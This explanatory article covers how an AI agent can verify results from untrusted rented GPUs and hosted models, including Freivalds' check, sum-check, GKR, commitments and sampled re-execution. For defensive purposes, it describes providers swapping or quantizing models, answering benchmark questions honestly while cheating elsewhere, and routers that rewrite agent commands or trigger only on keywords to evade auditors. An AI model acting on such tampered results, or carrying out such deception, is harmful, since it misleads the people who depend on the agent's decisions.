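# Verifying Results From Untrusted Remote Computers Before an AI Agent Acts on Them

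## The problem of acting on results from a rented machine

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a request to another service, and the software carries it out and returns the outcome to the model as input for the next step. Agents often order work that needs more computing power than their own machine has. Test suites, simulations and evaluations of other models usually run on remote graphics processors (GPUs), and the agent sees only what comes back over the network. The provider, meaning whoever owns or runs the remote machine, may have run exactly what the agent asked for, a job that needs less computing, or nothing at all. The difference matters most when the agent's next step is hard to undo, such as making a payment or releasing a new model to customers.

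### How agents rent computing power

The simplest arrangement is renting a GPU by the hour. The team behind SkyPilot, an open-source tool that launches jobs on many clouds, gave a coding agent 16 GPUs at the cloud company CoreWeave and left it overnight to improve the training script of a small language model. The agent started the machines itself. In eight hours it submitted about 910 five-minute training runs and used the score each run printed to decide whether to keep each change. About 700 runs gave valid results. The team estimated the total cost at under 300 dollars, with an H100, one of Nvidia's data-center GPUs, at about 2 dollars an hour.

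CoreWeave is an identifiable company, but on a marketplace the machine's owner can be anyone. Vast.ai, which matches renters with owners, advertises more than 20,000 GPUs on its *Rent GPUs* page, along with per-second billing, a five-dollar starting credit, and an interface that lets agents buy computing power on their own. In *Vast.ai*, a review for the ClusterMAX ranking of GPU clouds, Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain that renters generally learn where a machine is but not who runs it. Their first test machine was in Czechia, and they had to guess its operator from the IP address.

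Some sellers pool machines from private homes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (September 2026), the Salad network lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day. Far Labs, a startup in the same business, splits a model across several machines and reassembles their partial outputs, so a single answer can depend on several strangers. Buyers are attracted by the lower price. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), quotes one network's own figure of 70 to 85 percent average savings against Amazon's cloud.

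Instead of renting a machine, an agent can send prompts to a hosted model and pay by the token (a word or piece of a word). The agent then cannot control or inspect the software. According to *EigenAI* (2026), a proposal for reproducible model services, today's cloud services offer neither cryptographic nor economic assurance that the claimed model ran on the claimed input.

### An example

Suppose an agent maintains a service built on a model with 32 billion weights, the numbers learned in training. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download them. A new version has come out, and the agent must decide whether to switch to it. The agent rents GPUs, runs 500 diagnostic prompts of 4,096 tokens each (about two million tokens in total), and switches if the answers pass.

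A false pass, in which the new version goes live although a genuine run would have failed it, costs 50,000 dollars, and each hour of delay costs 200 dollars. Both figures are made up for illustration. With these figures, an hour of delay costs as much as a 0.4 percent chance of a false pass.

### What counts as a genuine result

A genuine result is the specified program's output on the specified inputs, delivered unaltered. Allen and colleagues write the core of this as Output = Program(Input). In the example, the program includes the new version's weights, the software that runs them and the settings that control how the model picks each token. The inputs are the 500 prompts.

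The word "specified" carries a good deal of weight here. In the SkyPilot experiment every training run had a fixed five minutes, and the faster H200 GPUs fitted more training steps into that time than the H100s did. Identical scripts therefore scored about 0.005 better on an H200, while the improvements the agent was hunting late in the search were around 0.001. Nobody had cheated. The job, as written, had no single right answer, because its output depended on the speed of the machine. (The agent noticed, and began to confirm its best candidates on H200s.)

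An agent can ask whether the provider ran the right program, whether it used the right inputs, whether anyone altered the output on the way back, and whether the result is true. Technical checks on the computation address all but the last question. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. A check can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Likewise, a bad model can genuinely pass 500 tests if the prompts miss its fault, a problem that better prompts would help with but better cryptography would not.

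### Who might cause a false result

The most obvious risk is a provider that cheats to save money. Volunteer computing projects don't pay their members, so members have no reason to cheat, but Lin and Zhang (2026) argue in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* that payment creates one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the usual methods in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. A provider can sell answers from a model with 405 billion parameters but run the 70-billion-parameter version instead. It can also quantize the model, storing each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight, the model in the example takes up 64 gigabytes and needs a data-center card. At 4 bits it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card, but its answers are slightly different. Cai and colleagues add that a provider may swap models just to balance load, in which case the buyer gets the wrong model even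 though the provider didn't mean to deceive anyone.

A clever dishonest provider does not swap in a cheaper model for every request. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for detecting such swaps, focuses on providers that replace only a small share of answers, which saves money while keeping most responses correct. Cai and colleagues consider a worse case, in which the provider recognizes well-known test questions, answers those with the advertised model and uses the cheaper one for everything else. An agent that evaluates a hosted model on a public benchmark and then relies on it for other work is vulnerable to this.

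Other providers skip work by stopping a computation early or inventing the output. In the example, a provider could run 50 of the 500 prompts and make up the other 450 scores. If the agent had asked only for a pass rate, it would receive one plausible number and couldn't tell from it that most of the prompts were never run.

Lin and Zhang observe that when honest work is profitable, a provider that cheats on a job saves less than the job pays. This limits the gain from cheating, but only for a provider whose motive is to save money. A provider that wants a particular decision, such as a competitor of the model's developer or a trader with a bet on the outcome, gains from what the agent does next. In the example, the rental fee is a few dollars per GPU-hour and the decision is worth tens of thousands, so any safeguard whose strength depends on the fee is weak against such a provider.

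A false result may also come from a router, a service that many agents use to reach hosted models from several companies through one address. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own to the model company, so it can read every message. It can rewrite a command before the agent executes it, replace a software package with a malicious one of nearly the same name, or attack only when a chosen keyword appears, so that an auditor's test messages come back clean. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) distinguishes the response that the model company produced from the response that the agent consumed. Some of the attacks it describes also rewrite the accompanying explanation to match the planted command.

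Finally, an honest provider can return a wrong result. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware faults and misconfiguration, along with compromised services, as causes of silent corruption in settings where other software treats a model's output as ground truth. Results can also differ when nothing is faulty. GPUs add long lists of rounded numbers in an order that varies, and the order slightly affects the sum. In a language model, these small differences build up across layers and occasionally make the model pick a different token. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) traces this nondeterminism to differences in chips, drivers and software libraries, and finds that some of it persists even when all of those match. A check that treats every mismatch as fraud will therefore accuse honest providers.

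### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Nearly every defense uses three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. An agent that has the official hash of the new model's weights can download all 64 gigabytes from a stranger, compute the hash of the download, and compare the two to know whether it has the right file.

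To sign messages digitally, a signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If a model company signed its answers, a router could not alter them unnoticed, but Xie and colleagues warn that agents cannot count on these companies to add signatures. A signature also doesn't prove that an answer is right, because a dishonest provider can sign an invented one.

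A commitment is a short value, usually a hash, that fixes data so that nobody can change it later without detection. To commit to many items, engineers commonly build a Merkle tree. They hash each item, then repeatedly hash groups of hashes together until only one, the root, remains. For 500 answers in a tree that joins hashes in pairs, this takes nine levels. After sending the root, the provider can reveal any one answer along with nine other hashes, and the agent can use them to recompute the root and confirm that it already covered that answer. The agent can therefore choose which answers to inspect after the provider has fixed all of them.

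Lin and Zhang combine these tools in the Open Inference Market, their design for a network of privately owned GPUs. Before a job starts, the gateway that hands out work signs an envelope containing the hash of the weights, the software versions, the settings, the price and a salted hash of the input. The salt is random data that stops outsiders from guessing a prompt by hashing likely ones. The worker signs what it returns. The signatures show that both sides agreed to the job, and an append-only public log keeps the operator from rewriting the record. The design still needs audits to check whether the worker computed what it promised, because neither the signatures nor the log can establish that.

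### What each approach asks the agent to trust

Trusted hardware is a processor with an isolated area that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The platform hashes the software loaded into this area and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The agent has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design, and anyone with physical access to the machine, since current server designs gave up resistance to physical attack to keep overhead low, as Allen and colleagues explain. The attested software can still be harmful, because an attestation "proves code identity, not benignity," in the words of Xie and colleagues. Boniardi and colleagues point out that consumer GPUs lack this feature, so most gaming PCs can't be used this way.

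A proof of computation is cryptographic evidence that a stated program gave a stated output. The verifier (the agent, or software that checks results on its behalf) can check the proof without trusting the provider or its hardware, and without fully re-running the program. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else, such as information about secret weights. The agent must still trust that certain mathematical problems are hard, that the proof software has no serious bugs, and that the program in the statement is the one it meant. The difficulty is that proofs take a long time to generate. Baser and colleagues describe proving times of minutes per query for large language models.

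Re-execution means running all or part of a job again and comparing the answers. An agent that repeats everything on its own hardware doesn't have to trust a provider, but it then has little reason to rent. If it hires a second provider, it trusts that the two won't collude on the same false answer. In refereed delegation, several providers do the same job, and the verifier settles any disagreement by finding and re-running the first step at which they differ. This works as long as at least one provider is honest. In all these cases, the agent must be able to tell a dishonest answer from a difference caused by nondeterminism, and it pays for the work more than once.

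An agent that relies on reputation assumes that a provider's past conduct predicts its next job. But anyone can generate new keys, so one party can pose as many independent providers or reviewers (Sybil identities) and abandon any account that gets a bad reputation. Some networks therefore require providers to lock up a deposit, which they lose if someone catches them returning a false result. The agent then relies on false results being caught and on the deposit being larger than the gain from cheating. A $500 deposit should deter a provider that would save $5 by cheating, but it may not deter one that stands to make $50,000.

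*VET Your Agent* (2025) argues that proofs, trusted hardware and repeated execution are each insufficient alone for agents that depend on hosted models. It considers trusted hardware insufficient because large services would have to rebuild their systems around it. That objection has weakened, since several smaller services listed by Allen and colleagues already run models inside trusted hardware for paying customers.

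### What the evidence can show

If its assumptions hold, a theorem covers every possible provider, including those that cheat in ways nobody has thought of. Lin and Zhang prove that cheating is unprofitable in their market if the chance of an audit, times the chance that the audit catches the cheat, times the money at risk, is at least the gain from cheating. They assume that earnings have real value to the worker, that the operator pays out and confiscates money as agreed, that verdicts arrive in time, and that auditors do not side with workers. These conditions have to be checked for each network because they cannot be proved mathematically.

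Overhead measurements are reliable for the machine, model and software that produced them, but they soon become outdated. Xie and colleagues report that their shielded router adds about six milliseconds of delay per request, which shows that the design is fast enough to use but does not establish that it is secure.

In a controlled experiment, researchers introduce the fault themselves, so they know the right answer. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish a model's output from that of its quantized copy, and accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than chance. This is good evidence that such classifiers miss quantization, but the experiment doesn't show how many providers quantize in secret.

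One working attack disproves the claim that a product is secure, at least for the version attacked. The lack of a published attack is much weaker evidence that a product is secure, because perhaps nobody competent has tried to break it.

Only observation of working services can show how often providers cheat or err in practice, and the observer seldom knows which model produced an answer. *API-TAIL* warns that comparing a service with a single reference installation confuses legitimate choices of hardware and settings with model substitution. Counts of cheating in working services can therefore include honest providers with unusual set-ups, and they omit undetected cheating.

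## Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly

Some answers take a long time to find but almost no time to check. An agent that pays for such an answer can test it without knowing anything about the provider. It can't check a model evaluation this way, because a list of 500 scores looks the same whether or not anyone ran the model. Since the 1980s, however, cryptographers have developed proofs of computation for almost any kind of result.

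### Results that carry their own evidence

Suppose an agent pays for the factors of 8,051 and receives 83 and 97. It can check the answer by multiplying them. For numbers hundreds of digits long, finding the factors takes far longer, but checking them still takes only one multiplication. The agent can also check a satisfying assignment, which is a choice of true or false for each variable that makes a logical formula true, by putting the values into the formula. Many planning and hardware-testing problems can be solved by finding such an assignment.

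To accept an answer as optimal, the agent has to know that nothing better exists, and the provider can sometimes prove this by sending a few extra numbers. Suppose a machine can take at most 4 jobs, of which at most 2 can be large. A large job earns $3 and a small one $2. The provider answers that two of each is best, earning $10, and adds two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. Doubling the first limit gives 2 × large + 2 × small ≤ 8. Adding the second limit, large ≤ 2, gives 3 × large + 2 × small ≤ 10. The left side is what the jobs earn, so no plan can earn more than $10. Mathematicians call such multipliers a dual solution, and one exists for every linear program (a problem with linear limits and a linear goal, where fractional amounts are allowed) that has an optimum.

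Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to an Anthropic article on formalizing the theorem. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. It then doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, an AI system or a dishonest provider. The agent still has to confirm that the theorem is the one it wanted and run the checker on its own machine.

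An agent that can choose which diagnostic to request from an untrusted provider should prefer one whose result it can check quickly. "Find an input that crashes this program" is a better request than "tell me whether this program passes its tests", because the agent can run the program on the reported input in seconds. But if the provider reports no crash, the agent doesn't know how thoroughly the provider searched.

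In the model-switching example, the agent could replace some of its 500 prompts with problems whose answers it can check. This would show whether those answers were right, but not whether the new version produced them, since the provider could have used a stronger model. To verify which model produced an answer, the agent needs evidence about the computation.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

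Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a scheme for checking neural networks that run on untrusted machines, points out that convolutions and batch normalization can also be written as matrix multiplication. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only n². To check a claimed product C = AB, the agent picks a vector r by flipping a coin for each entry, 0 or 1. It computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree. Here is an example in which the provider got one entry wrong, returning 51 instead of 50:

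```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |        | 43  51 |
```

There are four possible vectors, and two of them reveal the error.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
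| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

The chance of missing an error is at most 1/2, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D = C − AB be the matrix of errors, and suppose one of its rows has a non-zero entry d in column j. The check misses the error only if that row times the random 0/1 vector r is zero. Once all the entries of r except the j-th are chosen, this product is some number s if the j-th entry is 0, and s + d if it is 1. Since d is non-zero, at most one of these is zero, so the check catches the error at least half the time. With k independent random vectors, the chance of missing it is at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20.

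Computing the full product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. Twenty trials of the check, each with three matrix-vector products, take about one billion.

Random numbers from a large range catch errors more reliably than coin flips. Proof systems usually work in a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime p, where every result is the remainder after division by p. If the entries of r are random members of this field, only one of the p possible values for the last entry can let the error go undetected, so a single trial has a soundness error of at most 1/p. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) uses one random number and its powers instead of n separate random numbers. The soundness error is then at most (n − 1)/p, which is below one in 500 trillion for n = 4,096 and a prime near 2⁶¹.

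The provider has to fix C before it learns r. If it knew in advance that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C. The arithmetic must also be exact. Ordinary neural networks use rounded numbers, so an honest provider's Cr and A(Br) would differ slightly. Provable systems therefore use an integer model, a version of the network in whole-number arithmetic.

When a model generates text one token at a time, it multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector, and checking the product by projecting the matrix onto a random vector takes as much computation as the multiplication itself. *Slalom* (2018), which uses trusted hardware to check work done on an ordinary GPU, avoids repeating the projection because a network's weights stay the same between requests. Its verifier multiplies the weights by a secret random vector once and stores the result, so each later check takes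 only about one multiplication per input and output number. Reusing the secret for n checks raises the soundness error at most n-fold.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) does not require the secret. Its verifier samples only a few entries of each output. Sampling alone would usually miss a single wrong number, so the verifier first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads the error over many entries. Anyone can prepare the encoded weights in advance or check them. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the client's work, including hiding the input from the server, took 7 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds for doing the multiplication itself.

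In both designs the verifier computes the non-linear steps itself, so it must receive the intermediate results. It also needs the weights, or something computed from them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a model's computation, warns that an auditor who holds only a commitment to secret weights cannot run Freivalds' check on them. The agent in the example could run it because its model is public. To avoid handling the weights and the intermediate results, an agent needs a different method.

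### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a provider prove the sum of a polynomial's values over all the ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the agent needs only 30 rounds of messages and one evaluation of the polynomial to check it.

Thaler's example uses the polynomial g(x, y, z) = 2x³ + xz + yz. Its values at the eight inputs where each variable is 0 or 1 add up to 12, and the provider sends this total.

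In the first round, the provider adds up g over the four settings of y and z, leaving x as a variable, and gets 8x³ + 2x + 1. The agent sets x to 0 and to 1, gets 1 and 11, and checks that they add up to 12. It then picks a random number, say 2, and puts it in for x, which gives 69. The provider now has to show that g(2, y, z), added up over the settings of y and z, equals 69, which is the same problem with one fewer variable.

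In the second round, the provider leaves y open and sends 34 + y. The agent checks that 34 + 35 = 69, picks y = 3, and gets 37. In the third round, the provider sends 16 + 5z. The agent checks that 16 + 21 = 37, picks z = 6, and gets 46. No variables remain, so the agent computes g(2, 3, 6) itself. It gets 16 + 12 + 18 = 46, which matches the value from the third round, so it accepts.

Now suppose the provider claims that the total is 13. The correct polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so the provider has to send a false polynomial to match its claim.

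| Round | Honest polynomial | False polynomial | Agent picks | Honest value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 8x³ + 3x + 1 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + y | 34 + 3y | 3 | 37 | 43 |
| 3 | 16 + 5z | 16 + 11z | 6 | 46 | 82 |

The provider builds each false polynomial so that it passes the addition check, but each one leaves the provider with another false value to justify. At the end, the agent computes 46, whereas the provider's claim requires 82.

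A cheating provider escapes detection only if the agent happens to pick a number at which the false and honest polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so in a field of p numbers the chance is at most d/p per round and at most vd/p over v rounds. For the example, with a prime near 2⁶¹, this bound is 9/2⁶¹, or about 4 in a billion billion.

### From one sum to a whole computation

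To use sum-check on real data, the provider has to turn lists of numbers into polynomials. The list (3, 5) becomes 3 + 2x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. A list of four numbers needs two variables, and a list of a billion needs 30. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 3 + 3x, which matches the original polynomial only at x = 0. In a large field, changing even one number in a long list changes the polynomial at almost every point, so comparing two lists' polynomials at one random point almost always reveals any difference between the lists.

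Sum-check works well for a matrix product C = AB because each entry of C is a sum of products of matching entries in a row of A and a column of B. The agent picks a random point at which to evaluate the polynomial that represents C, and the provider uses sum-check to prove the corresponding sum. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this takes 12 rounds.

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes a protocol for checking any computation laid out in layers of additions and multiplications. The protocol, first published in 2008 and usually called GKR, starts from the claimed output and works backwards to the input, which the agent knows.

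Suppose the provider must square the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and add up the squares. The first layer produces 1, 4, 9 and 16, the second adds them in pairs to get 5 and 25, and the third adds those to get 30. Only two values feed into the output, so the provider can send both, and the agent checks that 5 + 25 = 30. The agent then turns (5, 25) into the polynomial 5 + 20x and evaluates it at a random point, say 3, which gives 65.

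If the pair sums are right, 65 must equal −2 × (1 + 4) + 3 × (9 + 16). The agent can work out the weights −2 and 3 from the random point. The provider proves this sum with sum-check, which ends with a claimed value of the squares' polynomial at a random point. A second sum-check reduces that claim to one about the polynomial for the original numbers. The agent has those numbers, so it evaluates the last polynomial itself. If the provider had claimed a total of 31 and sent 5 and 26, the value at 3 would have been 68 instead of 65, and the provider would have had to defend a false value at each later step.

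In general, let V be the polynomial for one layer and W the polynomial for the layer that feeds into it. Then

V(z) = Σ [ add(z, b, c) · (W(b) + W(c)) + mult(z, b, c) · W(b) · W(c) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of positions b and c in the feeding layer. The function add(z, b, c) is 1 if position z adds the values at b and c, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. Sum-check reduces a value of V to two values of W. The agent combines these into one by drawing a line through the two points, asking for W along the whole line, and testing it at a random place.

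For a computation with d layers and S operations, the agent's work grows with d × log S, plus the time to read the input and output. This bound requires wiring regular enough for the agent to evaluate add and mult without reading a list of every operation. Neural networks suit the method because they repeat the same few patterns.

The general protocol makes the provider do more work than necessary on matrix products. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for proving the output of neural networks, quotes an estimate that the general protocol takes the provider many times longer than plain multiplication, while a sum-check designed for matrices adds a fraction of a percent to the running time. Systems for neural networks therefore often use a separate protocol for matrix products. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) surveys further ways to speed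 up the provider.

### Lookup tables for non-linear steps

A common activation function replaces every negative number with zero, and softmax uses exponentials to turn a model's scores into probabilities. Both operations are awkward to express as additions and multiplications, so Benno and colleagues use lookup tables for such steps. A table lists each permitted input with its correct output, for instance (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

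A method called LogUp checks all the pairs at once. Random numbers first compress each pair into a single value. Suppose the provider looked up 3, 5 and 3 in a table that contains 3, 4 and 5. It reports that it used the rows 2, 0 and 1 times. The agent picks a random α, and the provider proves that

1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 3) = 2/(α − 3) + 0/(α − 4) + 1/(α − 5).

If the provider had used 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain the term 1/(α − 7). No term on the right could match it, so the two sides would differ for almost every α.

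In a finite field, this check would miss a false value that a provider used exactly p times, because those uses would add p/(α − 7), which is zero modulo p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving language-model output, works modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion and needs roughly 700 billion lookups for one long text. It therefore splits the lookups into groups smaller than p and checks each group separately.

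### Commitments to weights and intermediate values

These protocols end with the agent evaluating a polynomial at a random point. When the polynomial encodes 32 billion weights, the agent would have to read them all, and the provider might not want to reveal them. With a polynomial commitment, the provider instead commits to the whole polynomial before the agent picks the point. The provider then returns the polynomial's value at that point, with a proof that the value is consistent with the commitment.

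Thaler describes a simple design, but calls it impractical: build a Merkle tree over the polynomial's values at every possible point, then spot-check that the values come from a polynomial of low degree. Practical designs involve a choice between short proofs and weaker assumptions. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses KZG, a scheme that relies on elliptic curves. For a table of about a billion numbers, the proof of one value takes 1,472 bytes. But someone has to create KZG's public parameters from secret numbers and then erase those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Sable uses only hashes and error-correcting codes and needs no secret setup, but its proofs are far larger.

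ZKProof (2020), a community that works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs, explains that sum-check alone does not hide the provider's data or keep proofs short when the data are large. Researchers combine sum-check with commitments to get both properties.

Commitments also tie a proof to a particular model. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) lists three conditions for each matrix product: the input must be the output of the previous step, the multiplication must be correct, and the weights must match the commitment. Without the last condition, a provider could give a valid proof for the wrong model. In the example, the agent could download the new version's public weights once, compute the commitment itself, and use it to check every later proof.

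### Replacing the agent's questions with hashes

So far the agent has had to send a fresh random number after each message. This is inconvenient if it needs to store a proof, check it later or pass it on. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider produces the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. The agent recomputes the hashes when it checks the proof, so the provider can deliver the whole proof as one file.

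The hash must cover the provider's latest message. Suppose that in the sum-check example the provider knew before the first round that the random number would be 2. To support the false total of 13, it could send 8x³ − x² + 4x + 1. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12, which add up to 13. Its value at 2 is 69, the same as the honest polynomial's, so the provider could answer truthfully from then on and pass every remaining check. With Fiat–Shamir, changing the polynomial also changes the random number, so the trick fails. The hash must also cover the statement, including the input and the claimed output. Thaler reports that several popular systems left this out, which caused critical vulnerabilities.

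Even when the hashing is done correctly, a dishonest provider can try different messages in private until it finds one whose hash lets a false result pass. In a live exchange, it would have to try each message on the agent. If each attempt takes a second and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, a billion attempts would take more than 30 years and have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Offline, the provider could compute 2⁶⁰ hashes for about $2,800, based on a 2020 estimate cited by Thaler of $45,000 for nearly 2⁶⁴ evaluations of the hash function SHA-1 on GPUs. In the example, a false pass costs the agent $50,000, so a provider who gained even a tenth of that would profit. The usual recommendation for proofs without live interaction is a security level of at least 100 or 128 bits, which means an attacker would need about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps.

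Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs are independent random values. No real hash function is a random oracle, and researchers have constructed protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Thaler considered these protocols contrived in 2023, but later attacks have come closer to practical designs.

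### What soundness and zero knowledge guarantee

The formal guarantee consists of completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest provider can convince the agent, and in all the protocols above it always does. Soundness means that if the provider claims a false output, the agent accepts it with probability at most the soundness error, whatever the input and however the provider cheats. This probability comes from the agent's random choices, so the agent doesn't have to estimate how likely the provider is to be dishonest.

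The soundness error is the maximum probability that a check accepts a false result. The probability that an accepted result is false also depends on how often the provider cheats. A single trial of Freivalds' check with random 0/1 entries has a soundness error of 1/2, but if the provider always cheats, every result that passes is false. The distinction rarely matters in practice when the soundness error is 2⁻⁴⁰, but it does when an agent runs a weak check to save time.

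Freivalds' check, sum-check and GKR are sound even against a provider with unlimited computing power, as long as the provider cannot predict the random choices. Thaler reserves the word "proof" for such protocols and uses "argument" for those that are sound only if the provider cannot solve some hard problem. Adding a commitment turns a proof into an argument. With a hash-based commitment, the agent assumes that the provider cannot find two sets of data with the same hash. With a KZG commitment, it assumes that certain problems on elliptic curves are hard and that nobody kept the setup secrets. Solberg puts Sable's soundness error at 2⁻¹⁰³ in the random-oracle model.

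A proof that uses a commitment must also show that the provider has matching data, not just that such data exists. A hash function has far more possible inputs than outputs, so some data will match almost any commitment. Weights that match the commitment and give the claimed answer may therefore exist even if nobody has ever seen them. A stronger property called knowledge soundness ensures that the provider has such weights. If the provider cannot find a second set with the same hash, its weights must be the ones the agent expects.

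Zero knowledge protects the provider's secret. A protocol has this property if a program without the secret, called a simulator, could produce records of the exchange that look just like real ones. The agent then learns nothing from a real exchange that it could not have learned without the provider. A dishonest provider cannot use the simulator to cheat, because the simulator is allowed to choose the random numbers first and fit the messages to them, while a provider in a live exchange has to send its message before it sees the random numbers.

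Plain sum-check is not zero-knowledge, because the polynomials that the provider sends reveal information about its data. Benno and colleagues hide the polynomials inside commitments, but Solberg does not, and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak the weights of a closed model. This leak is harmless for the agent in the example, since the weights are public. Zero knowledge wouldn't make the result more certain or hide the agent's prompts from the provider.

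### What a theorem leaves open

A proof of computation establishes one exact statement, which may not be the one the agent needs. Sable's proof covers only an integer model derived from the published weights. If the agent tests the integer model and then deploys the original, its customers will use a similar model that the proof doesn't cover. The agent could deploy the integer model instead, or separately measure how much the two differ.

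Liang and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their method. They split a language model into a main part, made of additions and multiplications, and a small network that supplies correction values for all other operations. Their proof shows that the main part gives the claimed output for the correction values in the statement being proved, but not that those values are right. A provider could therefore choose false values and produce a valid proof that they lead to a false output.

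Modular arithmetic can create a less obvious gap. Modulo 17, 3 and 20 are the same, so a provider could replace one with the other and still satisfy every equation. A softmax over a million positions can produce sums of about 2³⁰, close to Sable's prime of about 2³¹. Solberg therefore proves, for each operation, that the numbers stay too small to wrap around. According to Solberg, FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving language-model output, also accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if the model had ended it there.

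*Seal, Then Sample* adds that its checks do not show how much physical computation took place. A provider could presumably resend saved output from an earlier run with a valid proof. This matters to an agent that pays by the GPU-hour, but not to one that only needs the right answer.

Even with the right statement, the software may not do what the theorem describes. If the verifier program skips a check, it can accept a false proof no matter how small the soundness error is on paper. Machine-checked mathematics helps with part of this. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers proved the soundness of its protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that carry it out. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using an AI model to formalize thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. Dalal considers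 the outcome strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for peer review. Neither formalizing the mathematics nor peer-reviewing it covers the code. Maverick alone has about 38,000 lines of Rust and 2,000 lines of GPU code, and the chance of a serious mistake somewhere in a program of that size is far greater than 2⁻¹⁰³.

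## Comparing answers from several machines: what can be proved

An agent can also check a result by repeating some or all of the work. This check works on the model the agent intends to use, rather than an integer version of it, but its strength depends on who repeats the work. The calculations below initially assume that honest machines always give identical answers.

### Re-running a random sample

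Suppose a provider returns many separate results, such as the answers to the 500 prompts in the example, and a share f of them is false. The agent picks one at random and runs that prompt again on a machine it trusts. With probability 1 − f it has picked a genuine result and finds nothing wrong. If it makes k independent picks, the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false result is

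1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 5 percent of the answers are false, 60 checks catch the provider about 95 percent of the time. (The formula allows the agent to pick the same prompt twice. Without repeats, the chance is about 96 percent for 25 false answers among 500.) The batch size hardly matters, so 60 checks would work about as well on a batch of 50,000 in which 5 percent of the answers are false. As before, the provider must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the agent will check.

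Sampling is much weaker when a few false results are enough to change the decision. If a single decisive answer among the 500 is false, 60 checks have a 12 percent chance (60/500) of including it. To reach 95 percent, the agent would have to re-run 475 of the 500 prompts.

How many answers a provider must falsify depends on how close the true score is to the pass mark. Suppose the new version needs 450 correct answers to pass and its true score is 440. The provider has to falsify ten answers, or 2 percent, and 60 checks find at least one of them about 70 percent of the time. If the true score is 449, one false answer is enough. The agent can protect itself by switching only when the provider reports at least 475. Any version with a true score below 450 then needs at least 26 false answers, and 60 checks find at least one of them more than 95 percent of the time. However, this margin also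 makes the agent reject some versions that deserve to pass.

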